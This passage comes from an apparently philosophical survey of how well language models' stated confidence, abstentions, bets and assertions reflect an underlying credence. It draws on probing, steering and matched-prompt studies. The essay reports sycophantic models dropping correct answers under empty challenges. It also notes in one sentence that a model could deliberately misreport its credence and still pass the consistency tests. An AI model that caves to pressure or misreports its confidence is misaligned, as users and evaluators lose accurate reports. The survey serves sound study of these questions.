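However, the same result can occur if the deflationary reading is correct. Suppose a model has equally strong evidence for two answers and should rate both 0.6, but random errors make one rating 0.7 and the other 0.5. If the model uses a threshold of 0.6, it gives the first answer and withholds the second. The errors then predict its decisions perfectly but don't indicate which answer is right.

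Because the conversations are separate, the prompt for the decision doesn't include the rating, so an error that arose only while the model was producing the rating could not affect the decision. The remainder must therefore measure something that influences the model on both occasions. This could be a readiness to commit, but it could also be a persistent misjudgement, for example if the model overrates a familiar but wrong option each time. Either would combine the model's evidence with something unrelated to the truth, and the statistics can't distinguish the two.

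In four of the eight pairs, the remainder's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so answers with a higher remainder were more often wrong. Kumaran also takes this as strong evidence against the deflationary reading, but the method may have produced this result. If nearly all the ratings are the same, the remainder falls as token probability rises, so it ranks answers in roughly the opposite order to token probability. For example, almost all of Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro were 100, so they contained very little information, yet their remainder had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness. This is close to the 0.21 that would come from reversing the order of the token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.79. Less extreme bunching of the ratings could explain the smaller reversals for the labels.

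The analysis therefore makes it unlikely that stated confidence is just a noisy copy of token-probability confidence. But it doesn't show that models asked how likely they are to be right report a readiness to commit instead, because they might be sincerely reporting a poor estimate of that likelihood.

### Activations after the answer

Kumaran also used two probes on Gemma 4's activations, one to predict whether the model would later abstain and the other to predict whether its answer was right. The abstention probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 and the correctness probe 0.66 on activations from immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. They reached only 0.68 and 0.53 on activations from the end of the question, before the answer. The results for Gemma 3 were similar. In both models, the two probes' directions in activation space were almost perpendicular, so an answer's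 position along one does little to predict its position along the other.

This is good evidence that something close to a decision exists before the prompt calls for one. The later prompt still matters, since Gemma 3 abstained on 68 per cent of SimpleQA questions with the warning and 46 per cent without it. Perhaps the earlier state ranks answers by how ready the model is to stand by them, and the prompt sets the cutoff for abstaining.

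The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is less informative than it looks. A model's decision depends entirely on its network and its prompt, so a probe can in principle predict it almost perfectly from activations. Whether an answer is right also depends on facts the network may not contain, and a probe cannot recover those.

To test whether these states affect the decision, Kumaran altered Gemma 4's activations while it was deciding, much as in the earlier abstention experiment with Gemma 3. This time the alteration was the difference in activations between the 100 answers with the highest label ratings and the 100 with the lowest, after removing the part that resembled the corresponding difference for token probability. Pushing the activations towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often on 200 other questions. Pushing them towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect,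 perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained to begin with. The part specific to token probability also affected how often the model abstained.

So Gemma 4's decisions seem to depend on at least two partly separate signals. Kumaran could not repeat the test in Gemma 3 because the two directions were too similar to separate. Neither the steering result nor the residual analysis shows whether the signal specific to stated confidence is a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness.

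### What risk weighting cannot explain

If stated confidence reflects readiness to commit, risk weighting might seem a natural way to explain it. A cautious model could report ρ(p), the weight it gives to its chance p of being right, instead of p. With ρ(p) = p², it would report credences of 0.45 and 0.9 as ratings of about 0.20 and 0.81.

But a risk function never changes the order of the answers, and AUROC depends only on that order. In the eight pairs without reasoning, the AUROC for correctness was between 0.62 and 0.80 for token probability but only between 0.53 and 0.65 for the stated confidence labels. If R and W are the same for every question, no risk function can explain this difference.

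Rounding could account for some of it, because a ten-label scale gives many answers the same rating, and these ties bring the AUROC closer to 0.5. But rounding would not by itself explain why Gemma 4's labels predicted its decisions much better than its more finely graded token probabilities did.

R and W may also vary between questions. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in an answer about a drug, where an error is nine times as bad as a right answer is good, and 0.6 in an answer about a film, where an error is half as bad as a right answer is good. The thresholds are 0.9 and about 0.33, so a risk-neutral model withholds the drug answer and gives the film answer. If its ratings were credence minus threshold, they would be −0.10 for the drug answer and about +0.27 for the film answer. These ratings would perfectly predict which answers the model gives, but they would rank the film answer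 higher even though the model has a higher credence in the drug answer.

This would make sense for questions with very different stakes, but it is hard to see why an error should be much worse on some of SimpleQA's trivia questions than on others. It seems more likely that a separate signal affects stated confidence. People's confidence in a choice can depend on cues such as how easily an answer came to mind, and Kumaran suggests looking for similar cues in language models.

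The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't specify any reward or penalty for errors. The user is fictitious, and the only hint about the stakes is the advice to be careful. We therefore don't know what threshold a model should have used, or whether it would have been less willing to pass on its answers if errors had done real harm.

### How models respond to advice

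Passing an answer to a user takes only one decision, but faith in Buchak's sense also requires persistence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examines how readily models change their answers after receiving advice.

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received either no advice or fictitious advice, attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent, that agreed or disagreed with its choice. In half the conditions the prompt showed Gemma its first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead. Gemma changed its answer 13 per cent of the time when the prompt showed the first answer and 32.5 per cent of the time when it didn't. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, these rates were 39 and 85 per cent.

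Seeing its answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21. This is odd because the answer was only a letter that the software had sampled from the model's own probabilities, with no reasons attached, so it provided no new evidence. If the same effect occurred in the Hammershøi case, a chatbot that happened to answer 1915 would become more confident in 1915 just from seeing its earlier reply.

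In an easy task about which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's right answer with a wrong one. Gemma changed these answers about three quarters of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw. The effect seems to depend on the answer being its own. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it 33 per cent of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports a similar bias in six open models, which were up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

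This bias might help explain the gap between stated confidence and correctness. In Kumaran's later experiment, the model saw its previous answer both when it rated that answer and when it decided whether to pass it on, whereas the token probabilities were taken as it answered. If seeing its own answer raises a model's confidence more on some questions than on others, the increase would affect both the rating and the decision without making the answer more likely to be right.

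The 2025 study also found a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose a thinker has a credence p in her answer, and an adviser with accuracy a chooses the only alternative. By Bayes' theorem, her credence should become

p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a).

This is below one half exactly when p is less than a, so she should switch only if the adviser's reliability, a, is higher than her confidence, p. Gemma switched far more readily when its own answer was hidden. The table shows the confidence below which it changed its answer more than half the time.

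| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below (Bayes) | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two options provides no information, yet Gemma often changed its answer to match one. On average, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only about 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this isn't just sycophancy, or deference to other people's opinions, because a sycophantic model should also overweight advice that agrees with it. They found both biases in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o as well. All these models are now old, and the answers were single letters.

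### Challenges without new evidence

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which asking "Are you sure?" made chat models abandon between 10 and 80 per cent of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording. Suggesting a specific alternative usually had more effect than expressing doubt alone, and repeated challenges overturned more answers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) considered only questions that a model kept answering correctly when the options swapped places. A challenge without any argument changed 38.6 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to these questions, 10.7 per cent of Mistral 7B's and 0.8 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's.

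A challenge can be evidence that an answer is wrong, so changing the answer is not always a failure of commitment. Suppose users ask "Are you sure?" after 30 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones. A model with a credence of 0.8 in its answer should lower it to about 0.67 when asked. If errors are harmful enough, that might be a reason to withdraw the answer and say "I don't know", but it would not be a reason to give a different answer, because the original is still the most probable one.

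If models treated challenges as evidence in this way, we might expect them to correct some of their mistakes. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges turned right answers into wrong ones but did not turn wrong answers into right ones. But *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a challenge can help a model correct itself if the model can reason before it replies. The two findings may be compatible if a model that must reply at once can only accept or reject the challenge, while one that can reason first can check its answer.

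Reasoning doesn't protect every model. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compared three models with and without reasoning when the user stated a false belief. Only Doubao with reasoning stayed almost as accurate. A persuasive argument may also lower accuracy more than a bare opinion does. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong suggestions to probability exercises. Accuracy fell by 34 per cent on average when the suggestion was a mistaken solution written by another model, compared with 11 and 7 per cent for two other kinds of suggestion.

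A model that abandons "1916" after an empty challenge might still have been right to give that answer initially. But if it switches to 1915, and R and W are the same for every year, caution cannot explain the switch. Either the model's credences have changed by more than the evidence warrants, or its replies no longer reflect its credences.

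## Whether one degree of belief explains a model's reports and choices

Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of having kidney disease at 15 per cent. In other conversations about the same patient, it calls the disease "somewhat unlikely", recommends screening when told to screen anyone with a chance of at least 10 per cent, and turns down a bet that is worth taking only if the chance is above 20 per cent. A credence of 0.15 would explain all four responses. Kumaran compared stated confidence with one decision about each answer. Researchers can also collect many reports and decisions about a single case and check whether one credence fits them all.

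### Belief as what makes behaviour predictable

Such a check rests on interpretationism. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. On Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's summary, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that this requires no particular internal state, only a pattern in the system's behaviour as a whole. So an interpretationist can ascribe credences to a model without a probe. Keeling and Street would require more, because on their reading a credence is a mental state that helps produce the model's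 behaviour.

Bryan Wilder, a machine learning researcher, argues that to attribute beliefs to a system, we must be able to predict it as a roughly rational agent whose beliefs suit its information and purposes. Predictability alone is too weak a condition, since a clock is predictable but nobody predicts it by working out what it believes. Without some such standard, we could explain any behaviour by inventing strange enough beliefs and preferences. If a chatbot answered "1915", we could say that it believed Hammershøi died in 1916 and wanted to mislead us.

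### Sixteen answers about each case

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the idea by giving nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease from their profile in an American health survey. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about the two conditions of a survey experiment and judged whether the first had produced a higher average response.

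Each case came with sixteen prompts, and every prompt asked the model to reason before answering. Three of them asked how likely the event was, and the model answered with a number, a label such as "Very unlikely" or a choice between ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these did not mention stakes, and the remaining twelve presented four levels of stakes in three ways. At one level, for instance, the three prompts were:

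- to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 per cent;
- to accept or decline a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise;
- to decide on screening when missing a case cost twice as much as screening a healthy patient.

A risk-neutral chooser should act above a probability of one third in all three versions.

Smolin and Wilder assume that one number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all sixteen answers about a case. This is the model's latent degree of belief. The probability that the model states equals z on average, with some random variation. For each yes-or-no decision, the link is

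logit Pr(act) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x). β is positive, so a higher z always makes acting more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β, and the value of z at that point is its fitted threshold. Suppose the fitted threshold is 0.20. If β is 5, the model acts about 15 per cent of the time when z is 0.15 and 81 per cent of the time when z is 0.25. If β is 1, these figures are 41 and 57 per cent, and z says little about what the model will do.

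The test is informative only if the links are this simple. If they could take any form, the digits of a single number could encode all sixteen answers, so z would fit every model perfectly.

### How well one number predicts the rest

The researchers fitted the links for each model and subject on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. On each test case, they estimated z from the three probability reports and predicted the thirteen decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, the chance that the predictions put two cases in the right order, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

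Replacing z with two numbers did not noticeably improve predictions of a model's answers. If the model's reports depended on one quantity and its decisions on another, two numbers should have predicted its answers better than one.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder left one way of presenting the stakes out of the fitting. For example, they fitted the links on the stated thresholds and the bets, then predicted decisions in the version with costs. In another variant, they also left out a subject and predicted decisions in it. The AUROC stayed close to 1 for the most capable models, but weaker models became considerably harder to predict.

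Asking a chatbot sixteen questions to find out one credence is impractical, so the researchers checked how much predictive power remains if they estimate z from the stated number alone. For example, if all the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated number gave 0.87, the stated number would recover 0.37 of the 0.40 above chance, or about 92 per cent. The actual share was over 90 per cent for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones.

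A capable model could produce these results without storing a number for its degree of belief. Since it reasons before each answer, it might write down an estimate such as "about 15 per cent" each time and compare it with the threshold. This would work as long as the estimates were similar from one prompt to the next. An interpretationist can count this as a belief, but Smolin and Wilder allow that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

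z is a degree of belief, not an outright belief. None of the sixteen prompts calls for an assertion without a probability or a choice attached.

### Bets and costs as a test for risk weighting

The matched versions of each decision are equivalent for a risk-neutral chooser but not for one with a risk function, so they can also be used to test whether a model is risk-neutral, although Smolin and Wilder did not design them for this.

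In the example above, declining the bet is worth 0 to a thinker with ρ(p) = p², and accepting it is worth −1 + 3ρ(p). She should therefore accept when p² is above 1/3, which means when p is above about 0.577.

In the version with costs, both options are gambles. Screening costs 1 if the patient is healthy and nothing if the patient is ill, so it is worth −1 + ρ(p). Not screening costs 2 if the patient is ill and nothing otherwise, so it is worth −2 + 2ρ(1 − p). Screening is better when

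−1 + p² > −2 + 2(1 − p)²,

which simplifies to p² − 4p + 1 < 0 and holds when p is above 2 − √3, or about 0.268. Not screening is the riskier option here, because its two outcomes are 2 points apart and those of screening are only 1 point apart. An aversion to risk therefore makes her slower to bet on the disease but quicker to screen for it.

The table gives her thresholds at all four levels of stakes. The ratio r is the gain from a winning bet divided by the loss from a losing one, or the harm of a missed case divided by the harm of a needless screening.

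| Ratio r | Risk-neutral threshold | Bet, ρ(p) = p² | Costs, ρ(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.577 | 0.268 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.447 | 0.131 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 0.057 |
| 19 | 0.050 | 0.224 | 0.027 |

When the prompt states a threshold, there are no payoffs to weigh, so a thinker's attitude to risk should make no difference. A risk-averse thinker should therefore have the lowest threshold for the costs, a higher one for the stated rule and the highest for the bet. For a risk-seeking thinker, the order is reversed. With ρ(p) = √p and r = 2, her threshold is about 0.11 for the bet and 0.36 for the costs.

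A special dislike of losing points would produce a different pattern of choices. Suppose a risk-neutral thinker minds losing a point 2.73 times as much as she values gaining one. Her threshold for the first bet is also 0.577. But in the version with costs, every outcome is either a loss or zero, so the factor of 2.73 applies to both options and cancels out, leaving her threshold at 0.333. The version with costs would therefore distinguish her from the risk-averse thinker, which bets alone would hardly do.

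Smolin and Wilder plot the fitted thresholds of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Weaker models' thresholds differed systematically between the equivalent versions, and models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt presented the action as a bet. Smolin and Wilder mention in a footnote that risk aversion could explain this. The higher thresholds for bets agree with the table, but equally well with a dislike of losses or a general reluctance to recommend gambling. Smolin and Wilder do not report that thresholds for costs were lower than the risk-neutral ones, the result that would favour risk weighting.

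These effects were largely absent in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds in the prompts. ρ(p) = p² would put its threshold at 0.577 for the first bet and 0.268 for the matching costs, so a model with roughly equal thresholds must be close to risk-neutral in these tasks.

Comparing thresholds between versions is safer than comparing them with the table's exact values. The scale of z comes from the model's stated probabilities, so a model that overstates them all will seem to have thresholds that are too high in every version. The table also assumes that correct decisions carry no penalty. The prompts for the survey experiments include this assumption, but with the prompts about patients and werewolves, the model has to judge this for itself.

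Some reports and bets contradict each other less than they appear to. Smolin and Wilder mention a model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance and turns down a bet on it at 2 to 1. A thinker with the risk function ρ(p) = p² would barely accept, because 0.60 is just above her threshold of 0.577. With ρ(p) = p^k, she would refuse if k were above about 2.15. So the refusal doesn't show that the model lacks a credence of 0.6, although it would be surprising in a model that took other bets with an expected value close to break-even.

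### The part that depends on the reasoning

One number per case may still be too few, because a model can reason differently about the same case on different occasions. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per subject five times, without asking them to settle on a probability. They then asked for a probability five times after each passage of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a single case came from differences between the passages, and the rest came from differences between answers that followed the same passage.

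In a second version, the researchers collected all sixteen answers after each passage of reasoning. Reports and decisions usually predicted each other better when both came after the same passage, but answers from a different passage still helped prediction. So the latent degree of belief is partly a property of the network and partly of a single run.

### What a decision reveals beyond the stated number

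*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests stated probabilities without assuming anything about what a model values. If a stated probability is the credence behind a decision, it should reflect all the information about the outcome that the model used to decide. Suppose a model gives a hundred patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them. If half of those it diagnoses have the disease and only a fifth of the others do, its decisions must have used information that was not reflected in the stated probability.

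Risk aversion cannot explain a failure on this test. Under Buchak's rule, a choice depends on the credence, the values of the outcomes and the risk function. If these are the same for two patients, the decision should not depend on which of them is actually ill. The researchers prove a corresponding result for prospect theory, a different account of how people treat risk.

The study tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In all sixteen combinations of model and task, the model's decision helped predict the patient's condition even when its stated probability was already known, though usually only slightly. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced prediction error by an average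 of 5 to 6 per cent for the two GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek, but by 15 per cent for Llama.

A second requirement is that when the stated probability of illness rises, choices should shift towards treating the patient as ill. Nine of the sixteen combinations clearly met this requirement, and six were at least compatible with it. Only Llama's choices on the fever cases moved in the wrong direction.

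Random variation in the reports could cause some of the failures on the first test. If a model's usual estimate for a patient is 0.6 but it happens to state 0.5, its decision to diagnose still reflects the 0.6 and so contains information that the report doesn't. Smolin and Wilder reduce this problem by estimating z from all sixteen answers. On their own measure of leftover information, highly capable models averaged below 5 per cent. The second study used different tasks and newer models, so we can't attribute the whole difference to better measurement.

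Neither test can prove that a stated credence is sincere, because a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its credence could pass both by making decisions that match the false report. Passing them also does not show that a model's credences obey probability theory, since models that did well on these tests did not necessarily do well on the averaging rule for credences.

### Beliefs decoded from the network

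The beliefs discussed so far were inferred from a model's answers. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, instead decoded them from the activations of the open model gpt-oss-20b as it moved around a small grid. To reach a goal, the model had to collect a key and pass a locked door. Probes estimated how the model represented its own position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers inferred from the model's choices how much it valued reaching each position.

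The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move minus the expected value of the move the model makes, both calculated from the decoded belief. Suppose a probe gives probability 0.7 to one cell and 0.3 to another. Moving right is worth 2 in the first cell and 0 in the second, while moving up is worth 1 in both. Moving right has an expected value of 1.4 and moving up has 1, so if the model moves up, the gap is 0.4.

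The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. But the decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning, and the probe's accuracy in identifying the exact cell fell from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent. Okcu and colleagues conclude that more precise beliefs about its position do not explain why the model's moves fit its beliefs better after reasoning.

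The evidence for this is weaker than the two averages suggest. The inferred values predicted only 29.2 per cent of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, while guessing among four directions would predict 25 per cent. The researchers fitted the two sets of values separately, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the second set described the model better. The model could also see the whole grid throughout, so a blurred reading from its last few tokens may mean that those tokens no longer represented the position, rather than that the model had become unsure of it.

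The experiments on the model's written reasoning are more telling. The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the text. Before that it often changed, but only 14 of 682 changes coincided with any of the model's reports about its surroundings switching between right and wrong. Adding one sentence that called the second-favourite move correct switched the preference every time when the favourite had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when it had at least 0.95. So the model's choice could change a great deal while its reports about the situation stayed the same.

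### Attitudes to risk across tasks

If a model has a settled attitude to risk, that attitude should show up in unrelated tasks. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models and 100 people steer a drone through wind and obstacles, decide how urgently patients needed care, and divide money between safer and more volatile investments. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the participants' choices into five levels, from most cautious to most aggressive, and fitted a curve showing the typical level at each danger rating. The curve's average height measures the participant's boldness.

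Five of the models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two, so across all six models the order in the drone task agreed only weakly with the order in the others. All six models fell within a narrower range than the people did.

The order is interesting because caution means giving a patient a more urgent rating but buying less of a volatile asset. The risk-averse thinker in the table above likewise screens sooner and bets later. But the study does not separate a risk function from a strong dislike of errors, and models might use the rating scale differently. If two models treat every patient identically but one rates the danger 20 points higher, that model will look bolder because it takes the same action at a higher rating. In the drone task, the model rated the danger after the flight,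 which could have influenced the rating.

To isolate a risk function, an experiment would need known probabilities and payoffs, as in Neth's method, or at least matched bets and costs like those of Smolin and Wilder.

### Training models to act on their own probabilities

Small models often fail at the simple step from a probability to a decision. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, according to the models' names. The cases came from 20 datasets on subjects such as loans, illness and equipment failure. The researchers first asked each model five times for a probability based on the evidence alone and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they showed the model the same evidence with the costs of each error, and it stated a probability and chose whether to act.

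When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Introducing payoffs also shifted the probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would. An attitude to risk cannot justify this shift, because payoffs are not evidence about whether, for example, a student will drop out. The shift lends some support to one of Moon's explanations for reversals under a rising threshold, which is that a number in the prompt can change the model's credence in its answer.

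But attitudes to risk could account for some of the contradictory decisions. The researchers count a decision as an error when it does not maximise expected value, and they describe the same stakes in eight ways that are supposed to be equivalent. To show the equivalence, they subtract each payoff from the best one available in the same circumstances. For the bet at 2 to 1, this gives the version with costs, in which accepting costs 1 if the event does not happen and declining costs 2 if it does. The subtraction does not affect a risk-neutral chooser's decisions, but it lowers the threshold for accepting from 0.577 to 0.268 for a thinker with ρ(p) = p². A consistently risk-averse model would therefore make decisions that count as errors under some of the descriptions.

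Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired each model's own earlier probability with the choice that maximised expected value. The examples did not correct the probability, so the training aimed for consistency rather than accuracy. After training on short direct answers, every model made fewer contradictory decisions, and its probabilities moved by only 0.02 to 0.12 when payoffs appeared. The drop in decision errors carried over well to new subjects, but less well to new descriptions of the stakes. When training had left out a whole type of description, the models still got 16 to 43 per cent of decisions wrong.

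Training on written calculations worked better for decisions. After it, three of the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2 per cent of cases with familiar types of description. But on unfamiliar types, three models did worse than their untrained versions did when told to reason step by step. They seem to have learned to do the calculation more reliably than to recognise when a new description calls for it.

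The researchers also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, leaving the models no threshold to apply. When they answered directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11 to 43 per cent of cases. After training on short answers, five of the six did so in at least 93 per cent of cases.

Training of this kind can give a model a risk-neutral commitment rule for decisions with stated losses. Because the training teaches the rule directly, the trained model's consistency is not evidence that models develop such a rule on their own.

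### How a report can fit decisions but not the truth

These results are compatible with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks a model's readiness to give an answer better than it tracks whether the answer is right. Smolin and Wilder test whether a model's reports predict its decisions, and the reports of Kumaran's models did. Smolin and Wilder's main scores do not depend on accuracy. If a model believed that heavy smokers had healthier kidneys, and both its probabilities and its screening decisions followed from this mistake, one latent number could predict its answers perfectly.

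The studies differ on what the stated number measures. If it expressed only a readiness to say yes, there would be no reason to expect it to match particular probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra's numbers roughly match them, since the model's fitted thresholds are close to those in the prompts. This favours reading the number as a probability, at least for that model and those tasks.

The tasks may explain much of the remaining difference. Smolin and Wilder asked about outside events, such as a stranger's illness, and specified the stakes in most decisions. Kumaran's models judged their own answers, with only general advice to be careful. Seeing its own answer can raise a model's confidence without new evidence. Some of Kumaran's models answered without reasoning, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap persisted in models that reasoned.

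The same differences are relevant to the finding that models abstain only slightly more often when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. GPT-5.6 Terra seems to adjust its decisions about patients to the stated costs, but it might not do so when deciding whether to stand by its own answer. Giving one strong model sixteen matched prompts about its own answers, with bets, costs and stated thresholds, would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model.

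## What a reader may infer from a model's assertion

Someone who reads "Hammershøi died in 1916" in a chatbot's reply usually sees only that sentence, not the token probabilities or the model's answers to matched prompts. The sentence might express an outright belief or a high credence. It might be the reply that scored best under some set of rewards and penalties, or it might express no attitude at all. Each reading leads us to expect hedges, abstentions and retractions in different circumstances.

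| What the flat answer is | When the model hedges | When it abstains | When it retracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outright belief | When it leans towards an answer without believing it | When it believes no answer | After good evidence against the answer, but not after an empty challenge |
| A high credence | More often as its credence falls | When no answer is probable enough | When new evidence lowers its credence far enough |
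| The best-scoring reply | When a hedged answer scores better than a flat one | When abstaining scores better than answering | When either the evidence or the rewards change |
| No attitude | Where similar text in its training contained hedges | Where training made "I don't know" likely | Where a retraction is a likely next reply |

Two of these readings can be true together. On the risk-weighted account, an outright belief is the option that scores best. But a quiz contestant can give the best-scoring reply without believing it. We can tell these cases apart by changing the scoring while keeping the evidence fixed. Models abstain only slightly more often when a prompt raises the penalty for errors, so they don't seem to work out the best-scoring reply for each prompt. Their unhedged answers could still be the replies that scored best in training.

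The view that an unhedged answer expresses no attitude is hard to test, because training could produce almost any pattern of hedges and retractions. But its defenders have to explain why Gemma abstained more often when researchers shifted its activations towards low confidence.

### Norms of assertion

What a listener may conclude from an assertion depends partly on the standard speakers should meet. The best-known proposal is the knowledge norm, which says that people should assert only what they know. Mandelkern and Dorst (2021), in *Assertion is Weak*, describe two arguments for it before rejecting it. The first, which they trace to Timothy Williamson, is that "How do you know?" is usually a natural reply to an assertion, as if the speaker had presented herself as knowing. The second is that "It's raining but I don't know it" sounds wrong, although both halves could be true. If chatbots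 followed the knowledge norm, a chatbot's assertion that "Hammershøi died in 1916" would indicate that it knew this. A model with a credence of 0.45 in that claim would break the norm by asserting it, even though the year is right.

Moss thinks how close to certain a speaker must be depends on the purposes of the conversation, and that no simple rule derives a numerical threshold from those purposes. Words such as "absolutely" raise the standard, and so can the mention of a possible error. Someone might say "It's 3:00" and then tell a friend who is setting a watch "It's 2:58" without having changed her mind about the time. A model that answers "1916" and later expresses uncertainty might likewise have had the same credence throughout, but changing its answer to "1915" would be a real retraction.

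Mandelkern and Dorst think assertion requires much less. In one of their examples, Liam thinks it is 55 per cent likely that John will bring Indian food for dinner, 25 per cent likely Chinese, 15 per cent Thai and 5 per cent Italian. If someone asks what John will bring, Liam can simply say "He'll bring Indian." In another example, Claire holds only a quarter of the tickets in a lottery otherwise like Steve's, and "It'll be Claire" still seems a fine answer to "Who do you think is going to win?" A game-show contestant can even admit that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started and then, when the host tells her to guess, say "The war started in 1760."

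Mandelkern and Dorst also point to how people invite and report assertions. People ordinarily ask "What do you think will happen?" to get someone to say flatly what will happen. If Liam says "John will bring Indian", we would report that Liam thinks so, but not that he is certain. They hold that speakers should say the strongest thing they believe about the question, where a belief is a best guess that balances accuracy against informativeness. In his earlier paper on the Lockean thesis, Dorst held that flat assertion requires being sure.

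This doesn't explain why "It's raining but I don't know it" sounds odd. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that a speaker must act as if she were certain, but only while making the assertion. She can add in a new sentence that it was a guess. They admit they don't know why such a norm would exist.

A critic can reply that Liam and Jill, who answers the question about the lottery, are making predictions or guesses, which have lower standards than assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that nobody has shown how to distinguish these acts without already assuming different standards. For a chatbot's reader, though, it matters more whether she can recognise a guess than what the act is called. Everyone knows that Jill can't know who will win a lottery. But the year of a painter's death is on record, so a chatbot that states it might have learned it from a good source or might be guessing, and the sentence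 would look the same. The examples show that an unhedged sentence can properly express a weak opinion, but not that readers will take it that way.

### Whether models assert anything

These norms apply to a chatbot only if it makes assertions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to think it does. First, post-training arguably gives chatbots the function of producing true and informative sentences, and many philosophers hold that assertion aims at truth. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. We complain about a false date in an answer but not in a short story, which suggests we take the answer to state the date as fact. Third, chatbots often defend what they have said, give reasons for it and withdraw it when someone shows it is unsupported.

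Williams and Bayne also set out objections to the view that chatbots make assertions. A system that has only ever processed text may not understand words such as "red" or "sad". It may also have no beliefs or intentions, and saying a sentence is not enough to assert it, as when someone is only testing a microphone. On Paul Grice's account, a speaker must also intend the listener to form a belief partly by recognising this intention, and chatbots may be unable to think about other minds in that way.

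The last objection comes from Butlin and Viebahn, who argue that a speaker can make assertions only if others can sanction it for speaking falsely. A person who says false things loses credibility, which harms her. Users can track a chatbot's reliability, and training can change its replies based on their ratings, but losing credibility doesn't harm a system that has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself after enough presses. Criticism changes its readings, but it doesn't seem to assert anything about the temperature.

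*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that the speaker's intention determines whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. It extends the point to all words, because the same marks could belong to countless possible languages. On this view, if chatbots lack the right intentions, their sentences have no literal meaning, and they assert nothing.

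Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, replies that maps and written notes have content even though they have no intentions. People draw conclusions from them, rely on them and correct them, as they do with a chatbot's sentences. Leighton concludes that chatbots take part in conversation and respond to its norms, but don't own their claims as commitments they could be held to account for.

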